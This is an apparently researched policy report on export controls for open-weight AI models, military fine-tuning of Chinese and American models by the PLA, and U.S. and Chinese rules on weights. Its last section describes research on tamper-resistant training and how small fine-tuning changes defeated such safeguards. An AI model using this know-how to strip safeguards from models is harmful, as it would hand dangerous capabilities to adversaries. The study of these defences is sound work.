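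Twenty-four chips would cost about $720,000 at the $30,000 apiece that Chinese universities have paid for restricted chips. A military research institute could afford that, but a small team like ChatBIT's might not be able to. If the estimate of GLM-5.2's size is right, its weights would take up about 375 gigabytes at 4 bits and fit on five H100s. Many laboratories would probably choose it over K3 for that reason.

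Running K3 for many users also takes more chips. It uses nearly three times as many active weights per token as DeepSeek-V3, so serving 100,000 officers with short answers would take about 60 chips instead of 22. Giving a thousand units their own private copies, on three servers each, would take 24,000 chips, compared with 8,000 for a compressed V3. The 24,000 chips would be only about 0.5% of China's estimated supply, but they would cost more than $700 million.

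A smaller model avoids these costs but is less capable. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, with 27 billion weights, runs on a single gaming card. It scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The choice will get harder as developers build larger models. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). At 4 bits per weight, a 10-trillion-weight model would fill the memory of 63 H100s.

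An engineer at Z.ai argued to Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest Chinese models changes little for China's security, because most people who download them lack the chips to use them on a dangerous scale. The same reasoning applies to small PLA units, but not to the PLA as a whole.

### Beijing's draft controls on its own models

China has begun to consider whether to keep publishing its best models. Chinese scholars have proposed "tiered governance", in which the rules depend on how sensitive a model is. Under a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University set out in May 2026, developers would only have to register ordinary open models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and fall under export controls. Developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security, or would publish it only within a strictly controlled group.

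In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed on 16 October to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The public could comment until 15 November, and the catalogue was still a draft when the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal analysed it two days later. But companies must already register before they export any of the listed technologies.

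| Technology or use | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive class | export ban |
| Agents for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | export ban |
| AI that generates and alters malicious code by itself | export ban |
| Models trained on "important data" (a lower class), with some exceptions | licence |
| Weights and other core technology of models with at least 2 trillion weights, at least 10^26 operations of training, or a place in the world's top ten | licence |
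| Publishing restricted AI technology as open source | automatic licence after registration |
| Technology that is already public | no control |
| Foreign customers' use of a model through an app, website or online service | no control |

Kimi K3 has more than two trillion weights, but Moonshot published them in July, so the draft would not apply to them. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. The automatic licence for open-source releases would allow most publication to continue, although the government would learn about each release in advance. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a commerce ministry spokesperson presented the controls as a way to prevent misuse while encouraging open-source development.

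None of this would restrict the PLA, because the controls apply only when technology leaves China. Cheung and Wang write that having the weights lets the armed forces run a model offline, and test and fine-tune it on classified data, without depending on a foreign supplier who could cut them off. If a developer stopped publishing its models, a PLA laboratory that now downloads them would have to ask for them. It would probably get them, since the PLA already buys systems from private contractors and the government has great power over Chinese companies. This might be slower, and the PLA would lose outside developers' improvements to public models, but it could have models that no foreign army could download.

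Other countries would lose more. Their companies could still use a withheld model through an app or online service, but they could not fine-tune it on their own machines, and the owner could cut off access. Governments that have built on Chinese weights would have to stay with older versions or find another supplier. Singapore's national AI programme, for instance, based a recent model on Qwen. China might treat its partners better. In answers published by the news site IT Home, the Ministry of Commerce promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding countries.

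Some companies have already become more cautious about what they release. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, according to Ding and Anderson. A PLA unit that wanted those skills in K3.1 Pro would have to restore them by fine-tuning or get a fuller version from Moonshot, if one exists.

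This also makes the lag harder to measure. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading its weights and running them on its own servers, which it could not do with a model that stays in China. If Chinese companies publish only weaker versions of their best models, foreign tests will cover only those versions, while the PLA may be working with something better.

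## The 2025 U.S. rule on model weights and its exemption for fine-tuned open models

China's draft controls would require a licence to export the weights of its largest models. The United States issued a similar control in January 2025 but never enforced it and has since abolished it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI Diffusion Rule, is still relevant because it was the only U.S. rule that dealt directly with fine-tuned open models. It set out how much further training a developer could give a published model before export controls applied to the result.

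### The control on closed weights

BIS published the Framework on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, which it placed under a worldwide licence requirement with many exceptions. It would also have imposed the first U.S. export controls on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. These controls covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if their training took 10^26 operations or more. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, and officials would normally have refused unless the recipient came from one of 18 allied and partner countries. Foreign customers could still have used the models through an app or online service.

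BIS said it concentrated on weights because, once stolen, they can be copied anywhere immediately. Someone who steals only a model's design and code cannot use the model without training new weights, which takes thousands of advanced chips.

The control also covered closed models of that size trained abroad on chips that fell under U.S. controls. A company would have needed a U.S. licence to export the weights of such a model, even if it had since fine-tuned them. On paper, a Chinese company would have needed a licence to pass the model to a PLA unit inside China, though the U.S. government could not have stopped the transfer.

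### How much fine-tuning the Framework allowed

U.S. export regulations do not cover software and technology that anyone can obtain, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, so the Framework did not restrict published weights. Fine-tuned versions were harder to classify because a company can download an open model, train it further and keep the new version private, which makes that version a closed model.

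BIS exempted such models unless the further training came to "more than 2.5 × 10^25 'operations'" or "more than 25 percent of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. Note 2 refers to the number of operations that a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model. If that number is N:

allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 25% of N

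The percentage would have mattered only once N passed 10^26. BIS knew of no open model that had taken that much training, so the fixed figure applied.

The figures of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% come from the control list entry, which is the part of the rule with legal force. BIS's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10^25 instead, and *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that criticises the exemption, gives 10^25 operations or 10%.

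DeepSeek-R1 is a demanding test of the allowance, because it took far more computing than any known military fine-tuning project. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours to turn V3 into R1. If its H800s had run at top speed throughout, which chips never manage, the training would have taken:

147,000 × 3,600 seconds × 1.5 × 10^15 ≈ 7.9 × 10^23 operations

All of R1's training used about 3% of the allowance, so DeepSeek could have repeated it more than 30 times. ChatBIT used an estimated 1.2 × 10^19 operations, about one two-millionth of the allowance. A laboratory would have to run 750 H100s for two to three and a half years to use it up.

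BIS exempted up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training, more than seven times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and described this as "a relatively small amount". Pistillo and Villalobos would have counted fine-tuning once it used more than 15% of the base model's own compute. For V3, that limit would be about 5 × 10^23 operations, one-fiftieth of what BIS allowed.

The allowance made no difference for the open models of early 2025. The control began at 10^26 operations, counting both pretraining and fine-tuning, and a developer who took V3 and used the full allowance would have reached only about 2.8 × 10^25. The allowance could only have mattered for a base model trained with more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and no such open model existed yet.

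BIS also tried to account for distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate it. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A modest model could therefore have crossed the 10^26-operation threshold by training mostly on a large closed model's output. But few companies would have reached the one-tenth mark, since even the text that Chinese companies allegedly took from Claude was tiny compared with a pretraining dataset.

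### Why BIS left open models alone

BIS accepted that open models carried risks but judged that their benefits were greater "for now". Small research groups use published weights to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies build products on them, including many of the best translation programs. Governments can also examine the models for dangers. BIS thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and promised to keep monitoring them. DeepSeek released its open model R1 five days after the Framework was published.

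BIS's judgement suits the aim of protecting the American lead in frontier AI much better than the aim of keeping useful AI from the Chinese military, which can do much of its work with weaker models.

The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, on the grounds that it would not be worth stealing. *The Open Weight Paradox* objects that every better open model therefore frees more closed models from control. That is true, but requiring a licence for a weaker closed model would protect very little if anyone could download a stronger one.

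Restricting publication would also have raised a constitutional problem. In the 1990s the U.S. government required a licence to publish encryption software online, and Daniel Bernstein, who had written some, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

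Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers model weights. Programmers write source code partly for each other to read, but nobody writes weights by hand or reads them as text. However, researchers publish weights with their papers so that others can check and extend the work. American courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, so the government would have to show a serious and specific danger.

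### The repeal

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Framework, two days before companies had to start complying. According to *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025), BIS said the rule burdened companies, offended countries in the Framework's second tier and had "stifled American innovation". None of these objections concerned open models.

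The control on weights stayed in the regulations for the next eighteen months, but BIS did not enforce it. In May 2026 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the decision not to enforce the Framework was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress, according to a July 2026 analysis on the legal news site Mondaq. The rule on remote access removed the control on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), and it sets no limit on fine-tuning open models in its place.

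### The guidance of May 2025

On the day it announced the repeal, BIS issued three pieces of guidance. One warned that using advanced Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend could violate U.S. export rules, and another described ways to stop smugglers diverting chips. The third is relevant to fine-tuning because it covers chips and computing services that companies use to train AI models for Chinese customers.

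Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises that third document. If a supplier provides advanced chips or related services to a cloud company that will train models for a customer based in China, BIS treats this as a "red flag" that the supplier has to investigate, because the model may be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A foreign company that trains a model which could support such uses also risks being put on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

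The guidance probably covers fine-tuning, though the summary does not mention it by name. The summary lists no minimum amount of computing, and BIS counted fine-tuning as training in the Framework. A cloud company that fine-tunes an open model on Nvidia chips for a Chinese military intelligence unit would therefore be taking a legal risk, even if the job took only a few hours.

But the guidance is aimed at suppliers of chips and computing, so it has no effect on a PLA laboratory that downloads weights and trains them on its own machines. It is also hard to apply to small jobs, because a supplier is unlikely to notice one customer using sixteen chips for a few hours, and the customer need not say what the model is for.

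### The letters about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict access to a model without any rule on weights. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department sent the company an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Mondaq, the department reportedly relied on the main export control statute and the existing controls for military intelligence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

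A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Later that month, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5 to approved American institutions. Commerce never published either letter in the Federal Register.

The letters worked because Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled. The government cannot use the same method to restrict weights that are already public.

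It is less clear whether a letter could stop an American developer from publishing weights. The regulations exclude software once it is public, so a developer could argue that publishing needs no licence. The government could reply that the weights are still private when the letter arrives. A court would then have to decide the free speech question that BIS avoided in 2025.

### What U.S. law requires now

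The table covers the main cases as of December 2026.

| Action | Does it need a U.S. licence? |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes a model's weights | No |
| A PLA laboratory downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on its own chips | No |
| A foreign data centre rents a Chinese company more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s | The chips need a licence |
| A foreign data centre rents a Chinese company a few chips | Usually not, unless the company uses most of the data centre or the supplier knows of a prohibited military use |
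| An American helps a Chinese military intelligence body fine-tune a model | Yes |
| An American helps the PLA fit a model to a weapon | Yes, from the State Department, whose policy is to refuse |

The right to publish does not depend on who downloads the model. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology has been on the Entity List since 2015, so American companies need a licence to send it products that the export regulations cover. Those regulations do not cover published weights, so the university can download them like anyone else. A developer who trained a model on secret or export-controlled weapons data could still break other laws by publishing the weights.

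Direct help is legally much riskier than publication. Americans need a licence to support Chinese military intelligence or work on weapons of mass destruction, even if everything they use is public. Under the separate rules on arms exports, helping a foreign military develop or use a weapon counts as a "defense service". These laws leave a gap for ordinary military work. An American consultant who helped a PLA supply unit fine-tune a model to sort its paperwork might not be covered by either set of rules, depending on the unit and the task.

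A rule introduced in November sets a threshold for the total computing power that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to companies based in China. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power was a service outside the export regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS says an older rule already required a licence for chips if one China-based company would use more than half of a data centre's capacity. The new threshold can also apply when a customer from another country trains a model for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of the new rule, because Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant it.

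The chip rules still restrict model weights in one way. Mondaq reports that cloud companies receiving H200s under the January 2026 licensing policy must promise not to transfer model weights trained on those chips. This might cover an adapter that a cloud company trained for the PLA on licensed H200s, but the same adapter could be trained on older or Chinese chips.

### Restricting American open releases

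The argument for banning open releases of American models is that military projects in China have already used them. ChatBIT and several others started from Llama, and the laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s probably wanted a Llama-based model too. If the U.S. had banned such releases in 2023, these teams would have had to use weaker Chinese models for a while.

By 2026 Chinese models could replace most of what a ban would remove. Mondaq reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Alibaba's Qwen was the basis of roughly 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. A ban would drive users away from American developers and hardly affect China's military.

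Allies would also lose if the United States stopped publishing open-weight models. By Mondaq's account, more than a third of the national AI projects that build on an open model use an American one. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to keep open-weight models as insurance against another sudden loss of access like the one in June. Without new American releases, most of the available models would come from China, which may restrict its own releases.

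A ban would make more sense for an American model far ahead of anything already public. The best American models, for example, can build browser attacks that K3 could not. If an American company published weights at that level, a PLA laboratory could have, within a day, an ability that Chinese companies had not managed to build. A narrow control could cover only models clearly stronger than the best open one, which would fit BIS's reasoning in 2025. It would delay China by perhaps six to eight months if Chinese companies kept catching up at their recent pace, and the American developer could still challenge it in court.

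### Controls on military data and on chips for running models

Controls on data make sense because a lack of training examples limits narrow military systems more than a lack of computing power does. The Justice Department set a precedent in April 2025, when it began restricting sales to China of large sets of Americans' sensitive personal data and of location data around certain government sites. Similar rules could cover data for training military models, such as recordings of radar signals. But U.S. law already restricts secret and weapons-related data, so new rules would add only commercial data that is uncontrolled today, and the PLA could still collect its own.

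Limiting chips that run models well would affect the PLA after it has adapted a model. BIS tried this in April 2025, when it required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip that is poor at training models but good at running them. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The government reversed its position in July, again without publishing any document, according to Mondaq.

The main difficulty is that few chips are involved, and China could reserve them for the armed forces. A limit would hold back Chinese companies with hundreds of millions of customers long before it affected PLA office work, though it could affect the use of very large numbers of military AI agents sooner.

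### Models that resist harmful fine-tuning

Henderson and colleagues proposed that developers train models before release to be easy to adapt to permitted tasks and hard to adapt to harmful ones. If this worked perfectly, the published weights would not help an adversary with the harmful task. The adversary would have to pretrain a model instead, so the chip controls would matter again.

Simply removing a skill is not enough, because a model that has lost it may regain it after a few steps of fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues therefore made the developer practise against an imagined adversary:

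1. The training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for a few steps, as an adversary would.
2. It measures how many errors the copy still makes on that task.
3. It adjusts the original model so that a copy fine-tuned in the same way would make more errors, while the original keeps performing well on the permitted task.
4. It repeats this many times with different settings for the adversary.

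In simplified form, the program looks for weights that make this number as small as possible:

error on the permitted task − λ × error on the harmful task after simulated fine-tuning

The factor λ sets how much the developer is willing to sacrifice on the permitted task to block the harmful one.

The 2022 test used BERT, a Google language model with about 110 million weights, and a set of short biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the harmful one was to identify their gender. The treated model largely failed to learn the harmful task and remained good at the permitted one. This was a fair first demonstration, but BERT is about 25,000 times smaller than K3, and the developers knew which task to block. Nobody can list in advance everything the PLA might want from a language model, and ordinary customers want much of it too, such as translation.

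In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues used a related method on a larger model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and reported that its safeguards survived up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Within months Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, including Peter Henderson himself, found that small changes to the attack could defeat such protection. In some cases, changing the random order of the training examples was enough.

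Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining has held up better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models' other abilities did not suffer, and they resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. By the rule of thumb, that attack took:

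6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

This equals the lower estimate for ChatBIT, roughly half a day on one H100. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s could run an attack that size in about half an hour, so the result shows that the models resist a casual adversary but is little evidence about a military one. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

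Filtering suits biological weapons because few legitimate users need detailed knowledge of them. Military planning draws on history, geography, logistics and engineering, and a model without that knowledge would be of little use. Cyberattacks fall in between because the skills used to find software flaws are also needed to fix them.

Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. They found that it still fell short of the company's best closed model. Developers can use such a test to estimate what an adversary might gain from the weights, and the result can justify withholding them, but testing does not make a published model any harder to adapt.

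Chinese developers had made limited progress by 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski note that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. The weaker cyber skills of Moonshot's and Tencent's newer models hinder foreign hackers more than the PLA, which could ask the developers for the original versions.
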